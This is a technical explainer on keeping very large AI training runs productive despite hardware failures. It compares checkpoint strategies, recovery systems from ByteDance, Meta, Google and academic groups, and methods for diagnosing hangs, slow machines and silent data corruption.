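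Kokolis and colleagues report that on Meta's research clusters, writing a checkpoint typically takes 5 minutes and a restart takes 5 to 20 minutes. They considered a run on about 12,000 GPUs on the less reliable cluster, where it would fail about every 2.4 hours. To reach an effective training time ratio (ETTR) of 90% with 5-minute restarts, they calculated that the run could pause for only about 10 seconds to write each checkpoint. With 20-minute restarts, it would miss that target even if checkpoints took no time, because each restart would take 14% of the average time between failures.

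The simple formula breaks down when failures come almost as fast as restarts, because it ignores failures that hit during a restart. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, worked out a fuller version that includes them:

total time / productive time = (M/τ) · e^(R/M) · (e^((τ+δ)/M) − 1)

Daly compared both versions with simulated runs that needed 500 hours of computing. The simple version did well with a day between failures but started to become less accurate at 6 hours. With only 15 minutes between failures, 10-minute restarts and 5-minute saves, it failed completely, while the fuller version still matched the simulations. In that case, the fuller formula gives a total run time of about 2,500 hours, even with the best interval between saves, 9.1 minutes.

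Meta's projection for 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, is in this range. Salpekar and colleagues calculated that such a run would spend 44% of its time training. That figure is too high because it leaves out repeated steps, but it is also too low because it assumes evenly spaced failures, when random ones would leave some long productive stretches. The two errors nearly cancel, since Daly's formula gives 45% with 30-second saves every 4 minutes. With a save every 33 minutes, it gives only 19%, because most stretches end before the next checkpoint. Continuous checkpoints that took no time would raise the figure to e^(−R/M), or 57%. Raising it further requires faster restarts, fewer failures or a way to keep the healthy machines working during recovery.

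Young's rule also helps in judging claims about new recovery systems. *PHOENIX* (2026) presents a method that swaps a failed machine out of a running job. In a test that combined measured recovery times with simulated failures, a job on 64 servers took about 30 seconds to return to where it had been. An ordinary restart took 150 seconds plus the time to repeat lost steps, and one of the two failures lost 82 minutes of work. But the ordinary version saved a checkpoint only every 5,000 steps, or nearly 3 hours. With 8.9-second saves and two failures in 2.4 days, Young's rule would have put the checkpoints about 23 minutes apart. The 30-second recovery is impressive, but much of the advantage in repeated work comes from the ordinary version's badly chosen interval.

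### How ByteDance shortens each stage

ByteRobust, the system that Wan and colleagues describe, tackles every part of the restart as well as the repeated steps.

To notice faults sooner, ByteRobust checks each machine directly instead of waiting for the 10-minute timeout. It looks for operating-system faults every 2 seconds, GPU faults every 10 seconds and network faults every 30 seconds. It raises an alarm about a network switch only after the switch misses two checks in a row. The checks put no load on the GPUs. If a check clearly traces a fault to one machine, such as a missing GPU, ByteRobust stops the job and removes that machine immediately. For most network problems, it waits for a second alert before acting, since a link often recovers by itself.

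When no machine is clearly at fault, ByteRobust stops the job and runs hardware tests. If the machines pass, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job on the same machines. If the job fails again, it undoes recent changes to the training code. As a last resort, it reruns a shortened version of the job on different groups of machines to find which group produces the fault.

The system doesn't always identify the exact machine at fault. It sometimes removes a whole group of eight when only one or two are faulty. That wastes six or seven good machines for a while, but a longer search would leave all 1,200 machines in the job idle.

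#### Spare machines

ByteRobust keeps enough warm standby machines that it expects failures to outnumber them only 1% of the time. It estimates a daily failure rate per machine from past records, then calculates how many standbys it needs with a binomial distribution, which treats failures as independent. For 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each, this gave four standbys, or 0.4% of the fleet. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the same rule would give seven.

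The spares already have their software installed and have passed a health check. In simulated removals, they made rescheduling up to 10.9 times faster than sending the whole job back to the queue. The assumption that machines fail independently does not hold when a shared part breaks. Wan and colleagues considered a broken switch that takes out 32 machines at once. The spares would replace four of them, and the system would have to prepare the other 28 from scratch.

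#### Code changes

Engineers often stop a run on purpose to change its code. They usually shut down the whole job and rebuild it, which took 768 seconds on the largest test system, with 16,384 GPUs. ByteRobust leaves the machines and their software environment in place and replaces only the code, which took 65 seconds. It holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, so that the run restarts once instead of twice. If no failure occurs within a set period, such as 24 hours, it applies them anyway.

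Stops like these can save more time than they take. ByteDance used them to install faster training code during two runs on 9,600 GPUs. By the end, the runs used their chips 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficiently as at the start. The second run had 31 such changes in a month, which would take about 34 minutes in total at 65 seconds each, or about 6.6 hours at 768 seconds each.

#### Checkpoints at every step

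ByteRobust copies each GPU's part of the training state to the server's main memory and sends a second copy to another server. It does this while the GPUs are busy calculating and the network between them has capacity to spare. The second copy normally goes to a machine outside the first one's groups, so it survives if the system removes a whole group. (If all the machines form a single group, the copy goes to a neighbouring machine instead.)

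In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, each save delayed training by at most 0.04 seconds, and saving at every step reduced training speed by less than 0.9%. A conventional save delayed training by 7 to 13 seconds, and saving that way at every step cut the speed to about 40% of normal. Keeping the copies nearby also speeds up the restart, because the job no longer has to fetch terabytes from remote storage.

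### How the incidents ended

Wan and colleagues looked at how failures were resolved in 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine flagged by the routine checks resolved 32.5% of the failures. Restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7%, the figure Kim and colleagues cite, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2%. Only 1.2% needed the shortened reruns. The remaining third fall outside these categories.

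Exact counts exist for two of the jobs. A three-month run had 175 incidents, including 20 deliberate code changes, and automatically removing machines resolved 128 of the 175. A one-month run of a different type of model had 125 incidents, including 31 code changes, and the same method resolved 71 of the 125.

ByteRobust usually resumed training quickly once it had located a fault. Recovery from CUDA errors took 93 seconds on average and 10 minutes at worst, while the usual approach of stress-testing suspect parts took 518 seconds. Recovery from operating-system crashes took 109 seconds. The paper also gives 10 seconds for GPU memory errors and missing GPUs, which seems too short for a complete restart, since even a code change took 57 seconds. Recovery from errors that turned the loss into an invalid number was much slower, averaging 71 minutes.

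At an ETTR of 97%, the three-month run lost about 65 hours, an average of 22 minutes per incident. If most incidents took only a few minutes, these slow cases probably account for much of the lost time.

### Restarts in under a minute

FFTrainer, the system that Zhao and colleagues built at Tsinghua University, cut the restart on their 128-GPU cluster from 994 seconds to 29:

| Stage | Conventional restart | FFTrainer |
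|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | 15 s | 6 s |
| Creating the container | 392 s | 7 s |
| Installing software | 421 s | 0 s |
| Reconnecting and loading the training state | 166 s | 16 s |
| Total | 994 s | 29 s |

More than 80% of the saving comes from the middle two rows. FFTrainer puts a complete software package on every available machine before training starts. Any well-prepared set of spares would also have one.

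The last row reflects a change in how GPUs get their positions in the job. Normally a GPU has to join the network before it learns its position, which it needs to know which part of the model to load. FFTrainer assigns the positions separately, so loading and reconnecting can happen at the same time. It also sets up only the few connections between servers that each GPU needs.

Like ByteRobust, FFTrainer saves at every step, and this slowed training by less than 3%. To limit the overhead, it copies only the state that no other replica holds, mainly slices of the optimizer's averages, into the memory of a neighbouring server. If two neighbours fail together, that backup is lost and the run must return to a full checkpoint, which the system writes about every 500 steps. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 servers, the copies in memory would be sufficient 99.5% of the time over a 12-hour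 period.

There is less evidence for larger runs. FFTrainer relies on one central coordinating program, which Zhao and colleagues tested with 32,768 simulated workers. Setting up their connections took 14 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for a single worker, so the program is unlikely to be a bottleneck. However, the test didn't involve GPUs, a real model or real network traffic between the workers.

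Kim and colleagues trained a model on 64 GPUs with Gemini, a system that keeps checkpoints in memory (unrelated to Google's models), and added spare machines that were partly set up in advance. A recovery still took 88 seconds, with 35 spent preparing the replacement and loading the checkpoint and 53 spent repeating lost steps.

Their own system, Leto, avoids most of this work when the hardware is still usable after a failure. A separate process on each server owns the memory that holds the model, so the model survives if the training program crashes. A standby copy of the program, on the same GPUs and with its connections already in place, then takes over from the point of failure. On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as with the best checkpoint systems they tested. If a machine needs a reset, repair or replacement, Leto falls back on an ordinary checkpoint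 and the run goes through the usual restart.

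## Training on while failed machines are repaired

Researchers disagree about whether hardware failures will limit the size of training runs. In 2024, Epoch AI argued in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* that they would not, even with millions of GPUs. But in 2026, Salpekar and colleagues calculated that at 100,000 GPUs, a 10-minute restart every 18 minutes leaves only 44% of the time for training.

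### Why the two estimates differ

Epoch AI took its failure rate from the Llama 3 run, which had one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. Like Young's rule, Epoch's formula for lost time balances the time spent saving checkpoints against the work repeated after failures.

The training state of the largest Llama 3 model takes up about 4.9 terabytes, and Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes a second, so a save would take about 2.4 seconds. With a save every 4 minutes, the run would lose 2.1% of its time.

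Epoch AI then estimated the cluster size at which the average time between failures would equal the time a save takes. With 2.5-second saves, that size is about 70 million GPUs. If each GPU instead copied its state into the memory of four others, a save would take 0.32 seconds and the limit would rise to 560 million. Google had already used in-memory copies in its largest training job for the first Gemini models, where they raised the productive share of the time from 85% to 97%, according to *Gemini* (2023).

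Epoch AI's formula leaves out the restart itself, although the article lists recovery among the losses from a failure and estimates in a note that reloading the Llama 3 state from storage would take about 5 minutes. A 10-minute restart after each failure would take up about 5.5% of the Llama 3 run's time, more than twice the total loss that Epoch AI counted. The time between failures would fall to 10 minutes, the length of such a restart, at 300,000 GPUs, whereas Epoch AI calculated that it would fall to the length of a save only at 70 million.

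The two estimates also use different failure rates, but this matters less. At 100,000 GPUs, Epoch AI's rate gives a failure every 30 minutes, while Meta's gives one every 18 minutes. With Meta's failure rate, Epoch AI's formula would still give 93% effective time. With Epoch AI's failure rate and Meta's restart time, restarts alone would take up a third of the run.

Most of Meta's 10 minutes goes into reconnecting the chips and completing a slow first step, so faster checkpoints wouldn't close the gap. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on much shorter restarts or on elastic training, in which the run continues on the healthy machines, with fewer chips, while the others are repaired.

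### How Meta keeps the other replicas running

Salpekar and colleagues built FT-HSDP, a system that restarts only the damaged replica. They divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192. The GPUs in a replica exchange data constantly, so they are all in the same building, where messages travel much faster than between buildings. Replicas exchange only gradients, and each GPU exchanges them with the 11 GPUs that hold the same part of the model in the other replicas.

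Suppose that a GPU fails during step 99:

1. The other replicas wait for the missing gradients until a 60-second limit expires, then drop the damaged replica from the exchange. NCCL can't easily change its list of participants, so Meta wrote its own software for this exchange. CPUs manage the connections, and GPUs move the data.
2. Each surviving replica checks whether all its GPUs received complete gradients. If they did, it updates its weights and goes on to step 100. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step. Its weights haven't changed yet, so it doesn't need a checkpoint.
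3. Training continues on 11 replicas, with 11/12 of the usual data in each step. Meanwhile, the system replaces the broken machine and restarts the damaged replica.
4. The repaired replica comes back without usable weights. Say that the others are about to start step 130. While they compute their gradients, the returning replica copies the weights and optimizer averages from the end of step 129 out of the healthy machines' memory.
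5. At the end of step 130, the healthy replicas contribute their gradients and the returning replica contributes zeros. The zeros don't change the sum, so all 12 replicas apply the same update to the same weights. They train together again from step 131.

The zero gradient lets the returning replica get the result of the step it missed without doing any of that step's computation. Otherwise it would always be a step behind, because the other replicas would have changed the weights by the time it had copied them, and they would have to pause to let it catch up. The same procedure helps a healthy replica that had to repeat step 99 after another had already moved on.

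Meta couldn't regularly reserve 100,000 GPUs for testing, so its engineers simulated a run of that size on ordinary CPUs. The simulation showed that agreeing on which replicas were healthy took 9 seconds, nearly half the length of a training step. The engineers cut that delay to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready.

### The test on 98,000 GPUs

The full-scale test used a model with several trillion weights, on GPUs in four buildings. Before any failure, each GPU ran as fast as it did without FT-HSDP. When the engineers then killed one replica, the whole run stalled for about 3 minutes.

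The first stall lasted about 3 minutes, roughly twice as long as Salpekar and colleagues had expected. A mechanism that smooths out sudden changes in power use had added 45 seconds, and a bug had added another 45. When the replica returned, the run lost a further 100 seconds, partly because the first step was slow and partly because the other replicas waited for it. The measured stalls add up to about 4 minutes 40 seconds. The researchers use a total of 3 minutes in their calculation because they assume that their fixes for the first two problems work, but they had not yet been able to test those fixes at full scale.

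They calculated the new effective time from this total. In every 18 minutes, all 12 replicas train for 8 minutes, 11 replicas train for 7, and the run stands still for 3:

effective time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12. Using 11/18 would give 68%, so the error is in the formula, not the result.) With the measured stalls, effective time would be about 72%. If failures came only once every 50 minutes, the rate that Meta's 32,000-GPU job implies, FT-HSDP would reach about 93%, compared with 80% for ordinary restarts.

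Most of the remaining loss comes from the stall. At 80%, each failure loses the equivalent of 3.6 minutes of full-speed training, and the missing replica accounts for only 0.6 minutes of that. Salpekar and colleagues plan to replace the 60-second limit with their diagnostic tool, which could find the broken machine sooner.

### Does the model get worse?

When a replica is missing, each step uses less data, so the gradient is noisier. Salpekar and colleagues tested whether this harms the model by training small models on 256 GPUs. The models used three billion weights for each token. They trained on 500 billion tokens, and the researchers started removing replicas after the first 200 billion.

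In the harshest setting, three replicas were missing at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss temporarily fluctuated more than usual, but the final loss and the results on four separate test sets did not differ noticeably from those of an undisturbed run. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations.

Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not carry over to full scale, where they could do only one short run. The small test was harsher in one way, because its repairs lasted thousands of steps, while a repair at full scale lasts about 30. But the full-scale model was roughly a thousand times as large, and a small model can't reveal instabilities that appear only in large ones.

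Google researchers found similar results in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens and shrank the batches to imitate failures on 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 69.7 on text tests and 59.4 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 without failures. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they look like noise. This is more evidence that smaller batches are harmless, but again from a small model.

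### Elastic training at Google

Google used elastic training for a full production run when it trained the Gemini 2.5 models on several pods, each with 8,960 of its own AI chips (TPUs), in more than one data centre. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour. When hardware fails, the run drops the affected group of chips, called a slice, and continues with the rest. This delays training by tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more to wait for replacement machines. Training runs at about 97% of normal throughput during the repair.

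Overall, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining 6.6% went to dropping and restoring slices. That is about 2 minutes an hour, which is consistent with several interruptions of tens of seconds each. The other half was lost in rare cases where the elastic system itself failed.

About 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model, which left about 89% of the total time for new progress. At that rate, a run that needs 90 productive days would lose 11 days.

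Google's stalls are shorter than Meta's partly because a single program controls all the chips and has access to the state of the whole run. Google's slices also seem to be a smaller part of the run than Meta's replicas, since losing a slice reduces throughput by about 3%, compared with 8% for a replica.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes optical switches that use tiny mirrors to connect blocks of 64 chips. If one block fails, the switches can connect any other working block in its place. A pod of Google's newer Ironwood chips can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 spare blocks, a ninth of the pod.

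Even so, the larger run was less efficient. Jouppi and colleagues compare the 93% for Gemini 2.5 with 97% for the first Gemini models, which Google trained at a smaller scale.

#### Removing the wait altogether

In both Meta's and Google's systems, the healthy groups still stop briefly when one fails. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this by letting each group train on its own. The groups send pieces of their weights to a central program in the background, each piece once every 24 steps. The program combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back, without waiting for slow or broken groups.

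*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives simulated results for chips that fail once a year on average:

| Simulated chips | Stop everything | Elastic training | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The percentages are the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps. Stopping everything looks better here at 150,000 chips than in Meta's calculation for 100,000 because the simulation assumes that regrouping the chips takes only tens of seconds. This outweighs the assumed failure rate per chip, which is more than three times the rate behind Meta's 18-minute interval.

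Training in independent groups changes the method more than elastic training does, because the groups' weights drift apart between exchanges. The 5-billion-weight model scored about the same as it did with ordinary training, even with simulated failures on 1.2 million chips. The largest model tested had 9 billion weights, so it is still unknown whether this holds for a frontier model.

### Recovering on the same hardware

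Kim and colleagues' Leto system keeps the model in memory when a failure leaves the GPUs usable, and resumes training on the same hardware. In their tests, resuming took 6 to 19 seconds, and the run repeated at most the interrupted step.

Keeping the model in memory is risky if the failure damaged that memory or happened halfway through an update. Leto therefore stores recovery data in the server's main memory, enough to rebuild 16 lost pages in every group of 1,024. It also updates the weights in small chunks and keeps the old version of each chunk until the new one is complete. Kim and colleagues crashed a run during updates and made parts of its memory unreadable. After each recovery, the loss matched that of an undisturbed run. These protections slowed normal training by 0.6%.

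The benefit depends on what share of failures leave the hardware usable. Leto's slowest recovery in these tests took 19 seconds. With the same recovery time in Meta's 100,000-GPU case, effective time would rise from 44% to 57% if 22.7% of failures left the hardware usable, as in ByteDance's large jobs, and to 84% if 73% did, as in the 256-GPU study.

Recovery in real runs would probably take longer, because Kim and colleagues caused failures by killing a program outright, which their monitor detected within a second. A broken network link can leave the run hanging without an error, and the system would have to detect that before it could start recovering. In their simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every 10 minutes, effective time is 95 to 96% if Leto can handle every failure. If it can handle none, it does slightly worse than the checkpoint system it falls back on.

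### Rebuilding the pipeline

Removing a whole replica from the run because of one broken server also idles many healthy machines. *ReCycle* (Gandhi, Skiadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 530 billion weights, where one failure would take 280 GPUs offline and cut throughput by about 11%.

Some designs keep those machines working by taking advantage of pipeline parallelism, in which each server holds a few consecutive layers of the model, called a stage, and passes its results to the server with the next stage. Each replica is a complete pipeline, so the other replicas also have a copy of every stage.

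*Oobleck* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) plans in advance how to divide the model among different numbers of servers. If a four-server pipeline loses a server, the system rebuilds it with three and fetches the missing layers from another copy of the model. It then gives the shorter pipeline less data and the others more, so the total batch size stays the same. A run needs at least three copies of the model to be certain of surviving any two simultaneous failures.

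Jang and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion weights on 30 GPUs, without repairing any that failed. Training ran at 4.33 samples a second when a GPU failed every six hours, and at 3.55 when one failed every 10 minutes. An older system that restarted from checkpoints ran at only 0.12, because it spent nearly all its time restarting.

ReCycle leaves the damaged pipeline in place and sends the failed server's work to the servers that hold the same stage in other replicas. Pipelines have idle time because later stages wait for the first results at the start of a step, and earlier stages wait at the end. ReCycle is designed to fit the extra work into these gaps.

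Gandhi and colleagues use an example of 12 servers in three pipelines to illustrate the difficulty. A normal training step takes 27 time slots. If one server fails and the others simply take over its work, the step takes 36 slots, because most of the extra work arrives when they are busy.

Splitting the backward calculation into two parts cuts the step to 29 slots. The previous stage needs one part immediately, but the other, which gives the gradients for a server's own weights, can wait until the server is idle. Letting each stage update its weights at a slightly different time brings the step back to 27 slots, so in this example the failure adds no time.

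In a six-hour test of ReCycle on 32 GPUs, one GPU failed every half hour and none returned, leaving 20 at the end. ReCycle kept 81% of normal throughput with the smallest model, roughly matching the average share of GPUs available during the test, but only 66% with the largest. In simulations of up to 1,536 GPUs with 10% of them broken, throughput was 0.5 to 11.5% lower than if it had fallen only in proportion to the GPUs lost.

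Salpekar and colleagues doubt that these designs would suit a cluster like Meta's. The slower links between buildings would delay pipelines that span them, and systems that use NCCL would still have to rebuild their connections after each failure.

### What each design costs

| Design | Spare machines | Memory | Data per step during a repair | Largest hardware test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-HSDP | Needs a replacement to restore the replica, but not to keep training | A full copy of the training state in each of 10 to 20 replicas | 1/12 less with 12 replicas | About 98,000 GPUs |
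| Gemini 2.5 | Not needed to keep training | Not reported | Less, with about 3% lower throughput | Full production run |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Not needed to keep training | A copy of the model in each group, plus a central copy | Less, by the missing group's share | Thousands of chips |
| Leto | None if the hardware still works, otherwise ordinary spares | 2.2 GB of GPU memory for the standby program in one test, plus recovery data in main memory | Unchanged | 72 GPUs |
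| Oobleck | None | One more copy of the model than the number of failures it must survive | Unchanged | 30 GPUs |
| ReCycle | None | Uses GPU memory that the later stages leave free | Unchanged | 32 GPUs |

Designs that need no spares still lose computing power until the broken machines return. An earlier system, Bamboo, avoided waiting for repairs by having each server also do a neighbour's work in advance. This roughly doubled the memory needed for the model, and in tests by Gandhi and colleagues it cut throughput by 29% even with one failure every six hours.

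FT-HSDP's main trade-off is between memory and replica size. With 24 replicas instead of 12, a failure would remove half as many GPUs from the run, but each GPU would have to hold twice as much of the training state. To make room, Salpekar and colleagues move the optimizer's averages into the servers' main memory and fetch them when needed, which takes about 60 milliseconds per gigabyte.

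## Faults that give no error message

Some faults stop or damage a training run without producing an error message, and they take far longer to resolve than crashes. ByteRobust, ByteDance's recovery system, resolved most infrastructure faults in a minute or two. But Wan and colleagues measured an average of about 71 minutes, and a maximum of two hours, to resolve cases where the loss became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as infinity minus infinity).

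NaN losses are rare. ByteDance had 148 in three months, compared with 19,968 CUDA errors. But a NaN loss took as long to resolve, on average, as 46 CUDA errors. If these averages held for every incident, NaN losses took about a third as much time in total as CUDA errors.

Hangs, slow machines and wrong numbers are hard to trace because engineers see the same symptom on thousands of chips. The healthy chips wait for one that hangs or slows down, and the gradient exchange mixes one chip's wrong numbers into the update that every replica applies.

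Testing the machines separately may not reveal the fault, because it may not recur. At ByteDance, one GPU fault caused errors only with a particular number format, and engineers needed more than 8 hours of stress testing to find it.

### Hangs

Another ByteDance incident, a hang caused by CUDA errors, took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. ByteRobust now diagnoses hangs by comparing stack traces, which list the functions each process is in the middle of running and so show where it has stopped. Most healthy machines in a hung run have stopped at the same point, waiting for the rest. So ByteRobust groups identical traces, treats the largest groups as healthy and checks what the outliers have in common.

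Wan and colleagues give an example with 16 machines in four pipelines. Machines 0 to 11 have finished their calculations and are waiting to exchange gradients. Machine 15 is stuck partway through a different exchange, machine 14 is waiting to send data, and machines 12 and 13 are waiting to receive it. These four machines form one pipeline, so ByteRobust removes all four and restarts the run without working out which one broke. In two long production jobs, this method resolved 24 of 300 incidents.

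Meta's diagnostic tool is designed to find the individual machine at fault. It first graphs the data exchanges to find the one holding up the others, then graphs which GPUs in that exchange are waiting for which. If GPU 1 is waiting for GPU 2, which is waiting for GPU 3, and GPU 3 isn't waiting for anything, then GPU 3 is the suspect. The tool can also tell whether a GPU never joined the exchange or joined and then stalled.

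The tool didn't identify the exact server in 2.2% of the hangs that Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused, mostly because it couldn't tell whether the sender or the receiver had failed.

### Slow machines

A slow machine can delay a run more than a hang does because training continues and nobody has to act. *Holmes* (2025), a study of training on tens of thousands of GPUs, found that some steps took more than twice as long as normal and that these steps lengthened training more than outright failures did. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components, with an average delay of 35%. On the 504-GPU cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery* itself, operators didn't record the speed of each step, so they noticed slow machines only when they compared whole training sessions.

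Meta's tool finds a slow GPU by measuring how long each GPU spends in data exchanges. The slow GPU has the shortest time because it joins last and hardly has to wait for the others. ByteRobust compares stack traces every 10 seconds for five rounds, flags the group of machines with the most outliers in each round, and then removes the group with the most flags.

Ordinary health checks often miss slow machines because they test whether a machine works, not how fast it is. *GUARD*, a system for large training clusters, adds performance tests that a machine must pass while it is out of the training run.

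But replacing machines doesn't fix every slowdown. In the study of stragglers on a production cluster, slowdowns came mainly from the workload, for example from an uneven division of layers between pipeline stages. At ByteDance, a diagnostic tool once caused a slowdown by removing a lock on the GPUs' clock speed.

Network congestion can also slow a run without triggering an alarm. It lasts 72 minutes on average, according to measurements cited in *MCCL*. If it halves the run's speed for that long, the run loses 36 minutes. MCCL reroutes the data while training continues. Switching routes took about 12 milliseconds on an 8-GPU prototype, but the evidence for large clusters comes from simulations.

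### How often chips compute wrong numbers

Silent data corruption means that a chip computes wrong numbers without reporting an error. Google estimated that it affected the training of the first Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to it, or one every nine days.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe AEGIS, a system that checks for corruption during training at ByteDance. Over 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. The table compares this rate with Meta's:

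| Jobs | Events | Average interval | Same rate at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 6 | 9 days | 35 hours |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 37 | 2 days | 15 hours |
| ByteDance, about 10,000 GPUs | 18 | 8 days | 19 hours |

The counts differ in what they include. Meta's 37 covers all interruptions from numerical errors, which came from only seven servers, so many were repeats. Even so, at all three rates, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have roughly one event a day. If each stopped the run for 71 minutes, the run would lose 3 to 8% of its time, or about 3 to 7 days out of 90.

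Some investigations take much longer than 71 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues report that tracing the 37 interruptions took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They could not have located the server this way if the error had spread through the whole model.

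### Why tests miss faulty chips

Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU that had already caused corruption, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The wrong results included numbers near zero, large numbers with the wrong sign, and infinity. The estimated error rate was two in a billion, presumably per number computed, and errors appeared only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

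*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by another ByteDance team, describes 23 faulty GPUs whose temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts gave no warning. Some of the GPUs made errors only in particular operations or number formats.

When a hardware fault gives no error message, engineers tend to suspect the software. In one case, engineers repeatedly restarted a training run from the same checkpoint after a loss spike. Six of ten attempts had a spike, but not always at the same step. A bug in the code would usually recur at the same point, so the engineers took the machines offline to look for a faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues say that teams often spend days or weeks looking for a bug before they consider the hardware. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes occasional loss spikes that turned out to come from one faulty GPU.

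Screening new chips isn't enough, because healthy chips can become faulty during a long run. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of ByteDance's confirmed cases. Another 25% appeared within two months, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

ByteDance's two estimates of how well standard tests detect corruption differ widely. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic detected 70% of cases, while Zheng and colleagues found that hardware tools detected 30%. The 30% figure appears to cover the 40 faulty GPUs that Zheng's system had found. If standard tests had already removed the GPUs that were easiest to detect, those 40 would be unusually hard to detect.

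### Repeating the run to find the machine

If standard tests find nothing, engineers can repeat part of the real training on small groups of machines. ByteRobust does this in two rounds. Here is how it divides 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23:

| Group | Machines in round 1 | Machines in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 6, 12, 18 |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 7, 13, 19 |
| 2 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 2, 8, 14, 20 |
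| 3 | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 3, 9, 15, 21 |
| 4 | 16, 17, 18, 19 | 4, 10, 16, 22 |
| 5 | 20, 21, 22, 23 | 5, 11, 17, 23 |

Suppose machine 13 is faulty. In round 1, group 3 fails, which leaves machines 12 to 15 as suspects. In round 2, group 1 fails, and machine 13 is the only suspect in that group.

Round 1 groups machines with consecutive numbers, and round 2 groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six. Four consecutive numbers always leave different remainders, so no two machines are together in both rounds. This works as long as the number of machines in each group is no larger than the number of groups.

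All the groups run at the same time, so the search takes two rounds however many machines there are. Repeatedly halving the set of suspects would take five rounds for 24 machines and 11 for the 1,200 machines of a large ByteDance job. To save time, ByteRobust removes some of the model's layers and uses fewer replicas, but keeps the division of work within each replica, so the machines do much the same calculations and exchanges as in the real run.

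The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. The fault must also appear in both rounds. If it appears in half of the replays, the search succeeds a quarter of the time.

#### Making runs repeatable

Comparing two runs number by number works only if healthy machines produce exactly the same results. Normally they don't, because many GPU programs add numbers in whatever order they become available. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum.

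Deterministic training fixes the order of operations and repeats the same random choices. Meta built a small version that runs separately on each server. Each server trains on the same data for a fixed number of steps and saves a checkpoint, and any server whose checkpoint differs from the others is suspect. To get identical results, Meta had to turn off some optimisations it uses in normal training. The test is also less realistic, because each server doesn't exchange data with the rest of the cluster.

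Zheng and colleagues rewrote some GPU operations to make the full production run deterministic. They measured a slowdown of less than 0.01% and a 70% reduction in debugging time. When something looks wrong, their system, SDCHunter, divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. It then compares short fingerprints of the results that pass between pipeline stages. If the fingerprints differ and it isn't clear which half is right, the system runs a third copy on spare machines to find out.

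SDCHunter replays fewer than 100 steps at this stage, and training resumes within an hour without the suspect group. A more detailed comparison then finds the faulty GPU in less than an hour, a task that used to take several days.

Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter found 100% of the faulty GPUs in production, but the comparison seems to include only GPUs that SDCHunter had found. In tests with artificial errors, it found 91%. Some of the faulty GPUs in production failed in fewer than one replay in a million, and it isn't clear how a replay of 100 steps could catch a fault that rare.

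### Checking while the run continues

Google repeats a step as soon as its numbers look suspicious, and compares the results from each chip. While training *Gemini 2.5*, it repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed real corruption, or one corrupted step in about 6,700. The other 94% were false alarms, each of which added only one step. At this rate, the repeats would add about 5 hours to a 90-day run. Google found faulty chips this way within a few minutes, whereas on earlier runs the search could take many hours and Google had to redo many possibly corrupted steps.

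In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) also found that recomputing the latest step limited the damage from artificial errors in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

A check for suspicious numbers will miss errors that look normal. Most of the incidents Lei and colleagues found triggered no NaN or infinity alarm, so AEGIS checks the calculations themselves. Multiplying two matrices A and B and summing each row of the result should give the same sums as multiplying A by the row sums of B. The second calculation takes much less computation, so the GPU can do both and compare them.

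Rounding makes this comparison difficult. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that such checksums didn't reliably detect corruption, and concluded that repeating calculations might be the best method. AEGIS does both, computing the checksums with higher precision to reduce rounding errors and repeating suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Training already computes some results twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares those too.

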